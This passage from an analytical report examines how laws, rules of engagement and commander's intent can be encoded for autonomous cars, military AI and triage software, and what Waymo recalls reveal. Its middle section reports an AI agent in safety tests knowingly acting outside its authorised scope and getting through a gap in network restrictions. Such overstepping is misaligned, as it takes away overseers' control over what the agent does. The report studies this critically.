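| Safe distance to the vehicle behind when changing lanes | Broken in about a quarter of lane changes | Broken in about a quarter of lane changes |
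| Alternate merging | Broken by about 1% of vehicles | Broken by more than 2% of vehicles |

The Chinese figures show how often drivers broke German rules, not whether they broke Chinese law. The results also depend on how the rules are defined. The team found many more safe-distance violations than an earlier study did, which it says is because it included reaction time. The team also used the recordings to find mistakes in its formulas, reasoning that a rule almost everyone seems to break is probably badly written.

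A car that learned by copying people will have copied these breaches too, so a new formal rule has to override learned behavior. Because people breach the formulas, a car that follows them strictly will also leave longer gaps than the drivers around it expect.

### Language models as translators

Writing formulas by hand takes experts a long time, so researchers have tried using language models instead. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) collected 20 rules about solid white lines from German court decisions and asked GPT-4.1 to translate each into Prolog, a logic programming language. Their best prompt had the model identify who must do what, describe the scene, and then write the code. With this prompt, the model translated 15 rules correctly, compared with 12 and 11 for two simpler prompts that each included 19 worked examples. With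 only 20 rules, a difference of three is weak evidence that the first prompt is better. The model also got one rule wrong with that prompt that it got right with both simpler ones.

With one prompt, the model mistranslated a lane for going straight or turning left as a lane for doing both. All three prompts failed on a rule that a driver must not start to overtake in a lane too narrow for passing without crossing the line. The model also tended to turn instructions such as "stop until the light turns green" into prohibitions with no time limit, so a car that followed them literally would never move off. This is partly because Prolog has no built-in operators for time. The model left "safe distance" as a label without a number, and did not consistently record which rule takes precedence.

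An earlier system, TR2MTL, translated traffic rules directly into a temporal logic with time limits. It reached 72.91% accuracy with GPT-4, according to *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025). Newer models are more capable than GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, so the error rate of about one in four has probably fallen. If a statute doesn't give a number for "safe", a better model can't find one there, but it could flag the gap for a person to fill.

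Software can easily catch a formula with invalid grammar. But *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) points out that a grammatical formula may still differ in meaning from the intended one. If a model put Atlanta's condition on the wrong side of the arrow, the formula would run without an error and might allow the turns the city had banned. Someone has to test the formula on examples with known answers, such as a right turn on red one street inside the zone and another one street outside it.

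### Looking up the law for a given scene

A correct collection of laws is useful only if the system finds the ones that apply. Jian and colleagues divided five Chinese legal documents into 310 provisions and described traffic scenes with 227 tags, such as "T-intersection". Software retrieves a provision only if the scene has every tag attached to that provision. If Atlanta's ban had the tags "red light", "right turn" and "Midtown", and the car's description of the scene left out "Midtown", the software would not retrieve the ban.

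They first tested whether a language model, Qwen3-8B, could attach the right tags to each provision. Without additional training, it found about 96% of the correct tags, but only about 19% of the tags it chose were correct. For example, it tended to tag provisions that mentioned traffic lights as being about intersections or crosswalks. After the team trained a short set of extra inputs for each tag, 76% of the chosen tags were correct, and the model still found 95% of the correct tags.

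The model then had to state what a car must and must not do in 896 combinations of tags, drawn from 5,897 recorded scenarios. Its answers scored 0.73 for duties and 0.77 for prohibitions, where 1 means the answer uses the same words as the reference answer. The best alternative methods scored 0.36 and 0.39. Word overlap is a loose measure of legal accuracy, because an answer with the wrong speed limit may differ from the right one by a single word.

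Jian and colleagues also tested their system on real roads, at a Chinese competition for 20 automated driving systems. Each car drove among virtual vehicles while an onboard monitor compared its path with the legal requirements. More than half the systems failed to give way properly to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles and pedestrians at marked crossings, and 85% crossed lane markings illegally. Experts confirmed the violations that the monitor reported. The team designed the 15 scenarios to provoke offences, so these rates don't represent everyday driving. The language model was used only to judge the cars, so the results don't show how well it would control one.

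*MILD* (2026) describes a design that would make rule changes easier to manage. It keeps short rules in a versioned store, labels each with its jurisdiction and clause, and retrieves the relevant ones for each decision. The system can log which rules it consulted, so an investigator could later tell whether the car was using an outdated version. But the part that checks decisions for compliance uses the same retrieved rules as the part that makes them, so any rule the search misses is also missing from the check.

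Delay is also a problem when the model works during the trip. In tests by Lin and colleagues, GPT-4o took an average of 5.56 seconds to suggest an action, and a small model running locally took 0.67 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 77 metres in the first case and 9 metres in the second. Newer designs are faster. *RAD-LAD* (2026) reports a language-based planner that makes ten decisions a second with written reasoning and twenty without it, on a workstation graphics card. Another solution is to let the model set the general plan while a faster controller drives. *Open-Ended Instruction Realization with LLM-Enabled Multi-Planner Scheduling in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) found that, with this arrangement, longer delays gradually reduced performance but left the safety measures stable.

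Speed hardly matters for a ban like Atlanta's. The city published the rule long before it took effect, so an engineer could run a model on the text once, in an office, and check the result.

### Giving the text priority over habit

A system that has found and understood a rule must still obey it. Lin and colleagues tested this with a driving system in which GPT-4o ranks three possible actions, such as slowing down and staying in lane. A separate program calculates every position the car could reach by taking the top-ranked action, and removes those that another vehicle might occupy. If no positions remain at some point in the next few seconds, the program rejects the action and checks the next one. If all three fail, the car makes an emergency manoeuvre. The check takes about 0.03 seconds.

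They compared two versions of this system in a motorway simulator. Both had the German rules on distance, braking and speed in the model's prompt, but only one also used the formulas in its check. The table includes DiLu, an earlier language-model driver, and gives the range over three traffic settings:

| System | Runs without a collision | Steps out of 30 with no collision or rule broken | Distance covered | Emergency actions |
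|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53–93% | 8–12 | 95–117 m | – |
| Rules in the prompt only | 100% | 13–17 | 86–114 m | 4–8% of steps |
| Rules in the prompt and the check | 100% | 20–21 | 70–86 m | 26–27% of steps |

When the rules were only in its prompt, the system broke at least one of them in about half of all steps. Adding the formulas to the check reduced this to about a third. Some of the remaining violations occurred because most runs began with the car already too close to the vehicle ahead. But with the formulas added, the car made emergency stops far more often and covered less ground. All the tests used simulation or recorded traffic, and the team plans to try the system on a research vehicle.

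Software agents, which use computers to carry out tasks for people, often have written instructions about which systems and actions are in scope. The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated environments and found that it sometimes went outside those limits. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and went ahead anyway, for instance because it judged the action harmless. In those cases it understood the rule but did not give it priority. OpenAI's standard safeguards were off during these tests, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation.

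In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model had become better at finishing difficult tasks, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes how OpenAI struggled to balance that persistence with respect for limits.

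A car is easier to constrain from outside than a software agent. Lin and colleagues' system has only 12 combinations of actions, and a program can check each one before the car moves. Nobody can list everything a software agent might do, but developers can restrict what it can reach. These restrictions can have gaps, and Digital Trends reports that one of OpenAI's agents got through a gap in its network restrictions. A car's checking program has a similar weakness because it blocks only what its formulas cover.

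For a single ban, a language model saves little work, because an engineer can enter the affected junctions by hand. A model is more useful when a company operates in dozens of cities, since a full rulebook for just one place may need about 200 rules. A model that drafts three quarters of them correctly could save months if experts find the errors in the rest. The results so far offer more support for using language models to draft rules that separate software enforces than for letting a model read the law and drive.

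Retraining may still be worthwhile later, because a policy that learned to turn right on red will keep proposing the turn in Midtown, and the checking layer will have to reject it every time. A developer could rely on the rule table from the day the law changes and add the ban to the reward in the next planned release.

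## Military trials and the problem of commander's intent

Atlanta published its ban on right turns long before the ban took effect, but in combat a plan can stop fitting the situation within minutes, and its author may be out of radio contact. Armies therefore give subordinates the commander's intent as well as their tasks. ADP 6-0 (2019), the US Army's publication on mission command, describes this intent as a short statement of purpose and desired end state that should let subordinates achieve the result without further orders when the operation does not go as planned.

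### Orders, intent and rules of engagement

Suppose a battalion commander orders a company to seize a bridge by dawn. The stated intent is to get a relief convoy across the river by noon to a town that is running out of food. The company arrives to find that the enemy has blown up the middle of the bridge, but a ford two kilometres upstream is unguarded. Seizing the bridge would obey the order, but it could get soldiers killed for a crossing that no lorry can use. A captain who knows the intent secures the ford and reports the change.

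Rules of engagement are separate instructions that define when and within what limits a force may start or continue fighting. If they forbid firing into the houses beside the ford, the captain may not do so, however good his reason for being there. He may depart from his assigned task to serve the commander's intent, but he must still follow the rules of engagement and the law of war.

Rules of engagement resemble the hard constraints on an autonomous car, and an order resembles a reward for one particular result. Commander's intent has no obvious counterpart in a reward function, because a captain uses it to recognise when following the order has become the wrong thing to do.

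### Artificial commanders with fixed rewards

Researchers have trained software "commanders" for simulated battles using fixed scores. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) uses two levels of policy in a two-dimensional air battle. The lower policies fly the aircraft, and a commander policy tells each aircraft either to escape or to attack one of the two nearest opponents. The commander gains 1 point when one of its aircraft destroys an opponent, loses 1 when it loses an aircraft, and loses 2 when one leaves the map. Smaller rewards of 0.1 encourage it to attack when an opponent is close and almost straight ahead, and to escape when the positions are reversed.

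If an attack ends in either a kill, with probability p, or a loss, its expected score is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. Ignoring the smaller terms, attacking has a higher expected score than escaping, which scores zero, whenever the chance of a kill is above 50%. A human commander whose aircraft are escorting a transport full of wounded soldiers might refuse a fight even with a 90% chance of a kill. The score has no term for the transport, for people on the ground or for whether the enemy is already going home. It also omits the penalty for shooting down a friendly aircraft, though this may matter little in practice because the policies that fly the aircraft were trained with a penalty of 2 for doing so.

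The terms that a reward does include can also be wrong. Selmonaj and colleagues wanted the attacking pilots to use ammunition efficiently, so they added a bonus to the reward for a kill. As printed, the bonus equals the share of ammunition already fired, which favours a pilot that wastes shots before hitting its target. This may be a misprint, but the mistake is easy to make and would be hard to notice from the number of kills.

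*On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes a test by the US Army's research laboratory that is closer to the bridge example. The laboratory adapted the computer game *StarCraft II* to represent an attack across a dry riverbed. The artificial commander gained 10 points for crossing and for each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for retreating across the riverbed and for each of its own units destroyed. Over 100 test battles, it scored slightly better than a human player did over ten, with fewer casualties. In a second, more realistic simulator with different rewards, it lost an average of 0.4 units per battle, compared with about 4 for a commander that followed rules written by military experts.

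These results are good by the scoring used for the battle. But a commander who learned that the crossing was no longer needed would want the force to turn back, and the reward would still deduct 10 points for doing so. Goecks and colleagues suggest adding reward terms based on the commander's intent for each scenario. That would help if the purpose were known before training, but not if it changed during the battle.

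They also worry that the policy will sacrifice units whenever doing so raises the final score, which a human commander might not accept. The penalty for losses is meant to prevent this, but they found it hard to balance against the other goals. They cite work by Boron and Darken in which changing the discount factor led agents to follow different principles of war, such as massing their forces. An early version of their own agent learned to drive armoured vehicles over impassable terrain because a fault in the simulator allowed it.

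### What the AlphaDogfight Trials rewarded

The best-known contest between a learned policy and a military pilot took place in August 2020. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, invited eight teams to build software to fly a simulated F-16 fighter in a dogfight, a close-range battle between aircraft. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the scoring and the entry from the defence company Lockheed Martin, which came second.

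An aircraft inflicted damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone in front of its nose. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

D = (3,000 − d) / 2,500

so the rate was 1 at 500 feet, 0.5 at 1,750 feet and zero at 3,000 feet. The reward supplied with the simulator was the damage dealt. A fight lasted at most 300 seconds, and an aircraft that dropped below 1,000 feet lost. The reward had no term for keeping a safe distance from the other aircraft.

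Head-on attacks score well under these rules. Two jets closing at 1,200 miles an hour cross the firing zone in 1.4 seconds. A jet that keeps its gun on target throughout inflicts about 0.7 units of damage in that single pass, and the near miss that follows carries no penalty.

Lockheed's agent shows how such a tactic can come from one term missing from the reward. It had three flying policies and a fourth policy that switched between them up to ten times a second. One flying policy earned reward for getting behind its opponent, as pilots learn to do. The other two earned reward for pointing the aircraft's nose at the opponent from any position, and Pope and colleagues report that these two therefore learned to attack from all sides, including head-on.

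An untrained agent almost never hits anything, so the team did not train on the final score alone. One version of the switching policy had little more than a reward for hits and a penalty for being hit. In 300 test fights, it won 91 more than it lost. Two versions with the same types of flying policy and extra terms for aim and altitude had margins of 119 and 126, though their training also started from a different mix of positions.

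The winning agent, from a small Maryland company called Heron Systems, beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). Lockheed's agent also won 5–0 against a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course. In earlier rounds against other software, Heron's agent flew straight at its opponents while firing and turned away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision (Center for Public Integrity, *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*). Pilots in training normally have to stay at least 500 feet apart and may not attack head-on.

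Those limits affected the result. The human pilot, call sign "Banger", began by following the basic rules, while the software had none to follow. Air Force Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reports that this gave the software an advantage, and that Banger survived longer each round as he tried to learn its methods. The software also reacted faster and, as Aviation Today (2020) points out, had perfect information about both aircraft, which no pilot has in combat. The software won 5–0, but the score doesn't show how much each advantage contributed.

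The software also did not break any rule its designers had given it. The 500-foot limit protects pilots in training, and nobody could die in the simulator. Whether a pass at 100 feet is acceptable in a real battle depends on the commander's goal and whether anyone is on board. An air force might accept it for a cheap drone defending a city but reject it for a crewed jet on patrol.

Pope and colleagues also found that their policies could behave differently on another computer. Results from different graphics processors differed by about one part in a million. At 50 decisions a second, these differences built up until the same starting position could end in a win on one machine and a loss on the other. The team fixed this by cutting off the extra decimal places during training.

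### Adding safety norms in the X-62A

DARPA next flew learned policies in a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 also called VISTA. Until then, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), the military had used autonomy only for predictable parts of flight with known rules, for example in a system that stops jets from hitting the ground. The first flights, in December 2022, used simulated opponents and weapons, with a safety pilot on board. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but some differences from the simulation.

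In September 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The teams worked up from defensive manoeuvres to letting the aircraft approach each other nose to nose. Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, reports that the two came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. That is four times the distance the training rules require and twenty times the distance of Heron's closest passes.

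DARPA says the software broke none of the training rules that set out pilots' safety and ethical norms (Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*). The safety pilots never had to take over (AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*). Officials did not name a winner, and the programme manager told Breaking Defense (2024) that asking who won misses the nuance of the tests.

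These flights are better evidence than AlphaDogfight that a learned policy can fight within human norms. But good behaviour in flight does not show whether the norms were built into the reward, a separate checking layer or both, which matters when the norms change. The teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. They had time to study each flight and correct the software before the next, which a squadron in battle would not have.

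DARPA continued the demonstrations in 2024. Its follow-on programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, moves from single dogfights to longer-range missions with several aircraft, each of which has incomplete information. The Air Force has also started flying prototypes of uncrewed jets meant to accompany crewed fighters. The first two designs, the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025, and the service began adding mission software from other suppliers in early 2026. A pilot who directs such aircraft will have the captain's problem in reverse, because the pilot must convey enough of the purpose behind the instructions for the machine to cope when they no longer fit the situation.

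### Describing a decision-maker by attributes

In the Moment, a DARPA programme announced in 2022, concerns decisions on which trusted experts disagree. Its test case is medical triage, deciding whom to treat first when there are too many casualties to treat at once. Since there is no agreed right answer to train on, the researchers describe how a particular person tends to decide and try to make software decide the same way.

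In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), a DARPA-funded study, Hu, Ray and colleagues tested whether a language model would make decisions that reflect a chosen attribute. Cognitive scientists wrote 62 scenarios about six attributes: following protocol, fairness, risk aversion, continuing to treat a current patient, moral desert (favouring patients who behaved well) and utilitarianism. Each possible answer is labelled as showing a high or low level of an attribute. The researchers gave the model a description of the attribute and the level they wanted, then counted how often it chose the answer with that label.

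The best model tested, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, scored about 50% without such a description. Adding the description raised its score to 79.6% for high levels and 76.1% for low ones, and a further step raised these to 83.0% and 86.4%. To get a decision for a very fair medic, for example, the software prompted the model five times to answer as a fair medic and five times as an unfair one, then subtracted the unfair votes from the fair ones. Using only the five fair answers brought no improvement.

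The method needs no retraining, so an operator could replace a cautious profile with a bold one in seconds. But the evidence for risk aversion is limited. Only eight of the 62 scenarios test it, so one changed answer moves the score for a given level by 12.5 percentage points. Protocol focus has only three scenarios, and because the main figures give all six attributes equal weight, one protocol answer counts seven times as much as one of the 21 utilitarian answers. Hu and colleagues warn that results for the smaller groups may be less reliable, and report that risk aversion was among the harder attributes to match.

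One scenario shows how hard it is even to label a choice as cautious. Six injured soldiers arrive at a field hospital, where a medic has one inexperienced assistant. They can split the patients, with the medic's three having a high chance of survival and the assistant's three a low one. Or they can treat all six together, giving each a moderate chance. The dataset labels splitting the patients as highly risk-averse.

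If the high, moderate and low chances are 90%, 60% and 30%, both choices save 3.6 patients on average. Assuming the outcomes are independent, the variance in the number of survivors is 0.90 for the first choice and 1.44 for the second, which supports the label. But a medic who doesn't want to leave anyone with a 30% chance would choose the second and could also call that cautious. Because the attribute does not specify whose risk counts, a commander who asked for a "risk-averse" medic might get one who makes either choice.

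### Newer tests of the same idea

*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) describes open-source software for comparing such systems side by side. In its example, a car has hit a thief and the person who tried to stop him, and the thief has the worse injuries. An ordinary model treats the thief first, but when instructed to give high weight to moral desert, the same model treats the other person first.

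They tested four general language models with instructions of this kind and two versions of Kaleido, a model designed to judge which values bear on a choice:

| System | Average over six attributes | Risk aversion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 65.7% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 74.1% | 62.5% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 75.0% | 56.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 75.3% | 87.5% |
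| Kaleido-L | 80.7% | 87.5% |
| Kaleido-XXL | 82.6% | 87.5% |

A model that ignores the instruction gives the same answer for the high and low levels, so it scores 50%. The smallest Llama model therefore did no better on risk aversion than it would have with no instruction about how cautious to be. The percentages are consistent with 16 answers per system, two for each of the eight scenarios. If so, the scores range from 8 correct answers (50.0%) to 14 (87.5%), and there are too few answers to rank the systems.

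Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DecisionFlow*, criticise the dataset more directly. They report frequent alignment errors in the original scenarios, and they revised and expanded the set to 200 examples checked by people. On the new set, GPT-4o without any special method chose the right answer 88% of the time when asked to show a high level of an attribute and 22% when asked to show a low level. It apparently kept to its usual preferences, such as fairness, when told to set them aside. An officer might welcome that in a case about fairness, but the same tendency could make it hard to get a bolder decision when an operation calls for one.

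Their own method raised the figure for low levels to 68%. It has the model list the options and the relevant facts, weight each fact, drop those with little weight and choose the option with the highest total. This makes the decision easier to inspect, but it also turns the instruction back into a weighted sum. The model now sets how much each outcome counts against the others, instead of the person giving the instruction.

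All these scores measure agreement with labels, but DARPA wanted to know whether people would trust the resulting systems. At the programme's launch, its manager, Matt Turek, described a blind test in which triage professionals would see decisions from people, ordinary algorithms and algorithms matched to a person's attributes, then say which decision-maker they would delegate to. High accuracy on the 62 scenarios cannot replace such a test, because a medic may recognise her own values in a system and still refuse to delegate to it.

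### Testing against military norms

DARPA has a separate programme, Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV), for measuring whether autonomous systems can meet ethical standards. In 2024, DARPA chose the programme's first contractors to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready a given system is to deal with it. The programme does not build weapons. Its benchmarks could become part of a release criterion, as the term is used for cars, while In the Moment concerns how the system decides.

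One contractor, CoVar, proposed representing each scenario and the commander's intent as a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts that both people and software can read. CoVar would then calculate a difficulty score from the graph. In the bridge example, the graph might link the convoy to the town, the town to its food supply, and each crossing to the convoy's arrival. Software could then work out that using the ford would still serve the commander's purpose when the bridge is broken.

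As with the driving benchmarks, the score would still depend on the values of the benchmark's designers, because they would decide what counts as difficult. A common benchmark would at least make that decision public, so that officers and lawyers could dispute it before a system went into service.

### Whether words can carry intent

The bridge example is the best argument for stating intent in language. A designer cannot write a reward for seizing the bridge that accounts for every way it might become useless, but one sentence about the convoy covers them all. A commander can give a language model that sentence minutes before the operation, and the model has learned from a great deal of text about rivers, lorries and towns short of food. It could also explain the plan back to the commander, as the Army expects subordinates to do, who could correct any misunderstanding before anyone moved.

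Attributes such as risk aversion describe how a person chooses between options, while intent describes what the options are meant to achieve. A cautious captain and a bold one could both go to the ford, but neither would go there without knowing about the convoy. A system would need both kinds of information, but the triage studies test only attributes.

The main objection is that people rely on much more than the written statement to understand a commander's intent. ADP 6-0 lists intent alongside competence, mutual trust and shared understanding. A captain who has trained with his commander and knows how she reacted when earlier plans failed can tell that "by noon" is firm while the choice of crossing is not. The written statement depends on this knowledge but doesn't include it. A model may fill the gaps with general knowledge that is wrong for the particular unit or war, and its explanation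 could still sound convincing.

An agent can understand an instruction and still disobey it, as the software agent that knowingly went outside its written scope showed. This is a particular problem with commander's intent, because military doctrine calls for subordinates to depart from an order that no longer serves its purpose. An agent that learns to do this may also depart from limits that were meant to hold. A human captain distinguishes those limits from orders he should depart from, partly because he will answer for the result, possibly before a court martial. A machine lacks this accountability, which institutions add to incomplete contracts between people.

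Engineers can enforce part of this separation from outside. A machine could choose freely between the bridge and the ford while separate software stops it from firing into a marked area. This works for limits on place, time and type of weapon, but much less well for a rule that depends on judging whether someone is surrendering.

### Who must exercise judgment

US policy leaves that responsibility with people. The January 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Such weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Those who authorise, direct or operate them must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

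The directive does not require a person to approve each target. American officials said at United Nations talks in 2018 that human judgment can cover how, when, where and why a weapon is used, without manual control of each shot. Critics object that "appropriate" is too vague to limit anything. Defenders of the wording reply that a missile-defence gun on a ship, which may have only seconds to react, needs a different kind of supervision from a drone searching for vehicles.

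The directive is stricter about intent for machines than doctrine is for people. An autonomous weapon must complete an engagement within a time, an area and other limits consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator before continuing, rather than find another way to achieve the purpose, as the captain at the broken bridge should.

Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior defence officials before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive this requirement in urgent cases. An approval does not cover a variant whose algorithms, mission, targets or surroundings differ substantially from those the officials reviewed. Guns that defend a base against incoming missiles under an operator's supervision don't need this approval. If engineers adapted such a gun to attack vehicles in a town,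 the exemption would no longer apply, even if the commander had clearly explained the purpose.

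## What recalls of driverless cars show about unforeseen situations

Driverless taxis already meet unforeseen situations on public roads, and some of their failures become public through safety recalls. When an American company finds a safety defect in its driving software, it must report the defect to the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The fix counts as a recall even if the company updates the software remotely. Waymo filed at least five such recalls between December 2025 and November 2026.

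### Why cars that had stopped for a school bus drove on

In the United States, traffic generally has to wait while a school bus flashes its red lights and extends a stop sign for children getting on or off. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the sign was still out.

Waymo explains the behaviour in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had features to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classed a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off to clear the way.

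The filing contains no formula, but a simplified pair of rules shows how this can happen. Suppose a car follows the first rule that applies:

1. If you are probably blocking a priority vehicle, move.
2. If a school bus has its stop arm out, stay still.

Suppose also that "probably" means a chance above 50%. If the old software estimates the chance at 20% when a bus is loading, the first rule doesn't apply and the car stays still. If the new software estimates it at 60%, the first rule applies and the car drives on. The rules and their order haven't changed. The order was wrong from the start, but nobody could have seen that from the car's behaviour while the estimates were too low for the first rule to apply. Weighted penalties can fail in the same way, because a car multiplies each penalty by its estimate of how likely the outcome is.

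Any change to the software that estimates what is happening can make an old priority apply where it did not before. A developer who reviews the objective only when somebody edits it will therefore miss this kind of fault.

To fix the problem, Waymo changed the order of its cars' priorities so that they no longer rank clearing the way above staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. If engineers had corrected only the predictions, the problem might have returned in the next release.

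Removing the features would have caused other problems. In early March 2026, a Waymo taxi blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, and a police officer had to get in and drive the taxi away, according to Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026). The cause of that failure is not public. But adjusting a single weight on clearing the way cannot fix both problems, because raising it would help the ambulance and also make the school-bus error more likely.

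All 3,067 driving systems covered by the recall had the defect. Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then drove past it. Its engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and the fix had reached every car by 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour and of no collisions. Before deciding on a recall, its Safety Board also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

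### Violations after the fix

*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Austin school district had documented 23 violations that school year by late January 2026, some of them after the recall. On 19 December 2025, a Waymo car drove through the opposing lane while a child was preparing to cross to a school bus with its stop arm out.

One later case had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up pupils. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered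 "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the stop.

The car had stopped correctly and sent a sensible question. Preliminary findings suggest that the new order of priorities didn't help because the car was relying on a false statement about the scene. Asking a person is the usual remedy when a machine is uncertain, and inverse reward design also relies on it, but it works only if the person sees the scene correctly.

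On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a remedy had worked. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the agency said most of the incidents had happened after Waymo completed the fix. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026.

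Neither statement shows whether the fix worked. The defective software was in wide use for about two months, and almost a year passed between the fix and the query, so most incidents could have happened after the fix even if the weekly rate had dropped. The lack of citations since March is some evidence of improvement, because that period includes parts of two school terms. But schools close in summer, and police issue a citation only when a camera or a witness records the offence.

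### Work zones and the return to freeways

Waymo's taxis began using freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists one event on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April in which cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned work zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learn of closures and respond to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

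The recall covered 3,871 systems. According to the filing, the cars in the May events gave too much priority to avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or" did not recognise the work zone. This wording leaves open whether the cars recognised the zone but gave priority to avoiding another danger, never recognised it, or did some mixture of the two.

In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, passenger Elliot Slade said that lanes were merging all around his taxi in May and that it sped up as it went through the zone. The car may have been trying to get clear of merging traffic, or it may have mistaken the coned-off lane for an open one. His account does not show which.

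The two faults need different repairs, because ranking work zones higher has no effect if the car fails to recognise them, and better recognition does little if it still ranks something else above them. Waymo changed both. In the filing it sent to NHTSA on 17 June, it promised only unspecified software improvements and operating procedures. The amended version of 2 July lists better recognition, a higher priority for work zones over other hazards, and a lower speed whenever a car detects that it may be in one, which helps even before the car is sure.

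Waymo says in the amended filing that freeway driving began to resume on 25 June. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the return on 29 July.

The problem came back in the autumn, when three taxis entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were carrying out a traffic break, in which police hold back all the lanes behind them. On 11 November, under state rules from 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. It called them "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and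 other such situations. Waymo had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas, but after the ban it suspended them nationwide, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

On 19 November, Waymo filed recall 26E-086, which concerns closed freeway lanes. According to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, the filing lists eight events between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The recall covers the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo said the fault arises in unusual circumstances and had caused no collisions or injuries. It had no final fix when it filed, so the interim remedy is to keep the vehicles off freeways.

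Press accounts of the filing give no cause. The taxi at the traffic break briefly used the shoulder until the officers closed that too, so it may have treated the patrol cars as slow traffic to overtake, which would be good driving in ordinary conditions.

Remote help is also less useful at freeway speed. Andrew Hawkins, transport editor of The Verge, points out in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) that delays in communication matter much more at 70 miles per hour. A car at that speed covers about 31 metres a second, so it would travel more than 150 metres during a five-second exchange.

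### A flooded road and a hidden police officer

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept driving. The recall covered 3,791 systems.

The car had detected the hazard, so this was not simply a failure of perception. The software may have given too much weight to keeping moving on a fast road, where stopping carries its own risk, or it may have underestimated the water's depth. Waymo first responded with weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood, which it could do without knowing the cause. The ban on freeway trips works in the same way. Narrowing the operating domain protects people while engineers look for the cause, but it does not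 make the car better at handling a flood it meets anyway.

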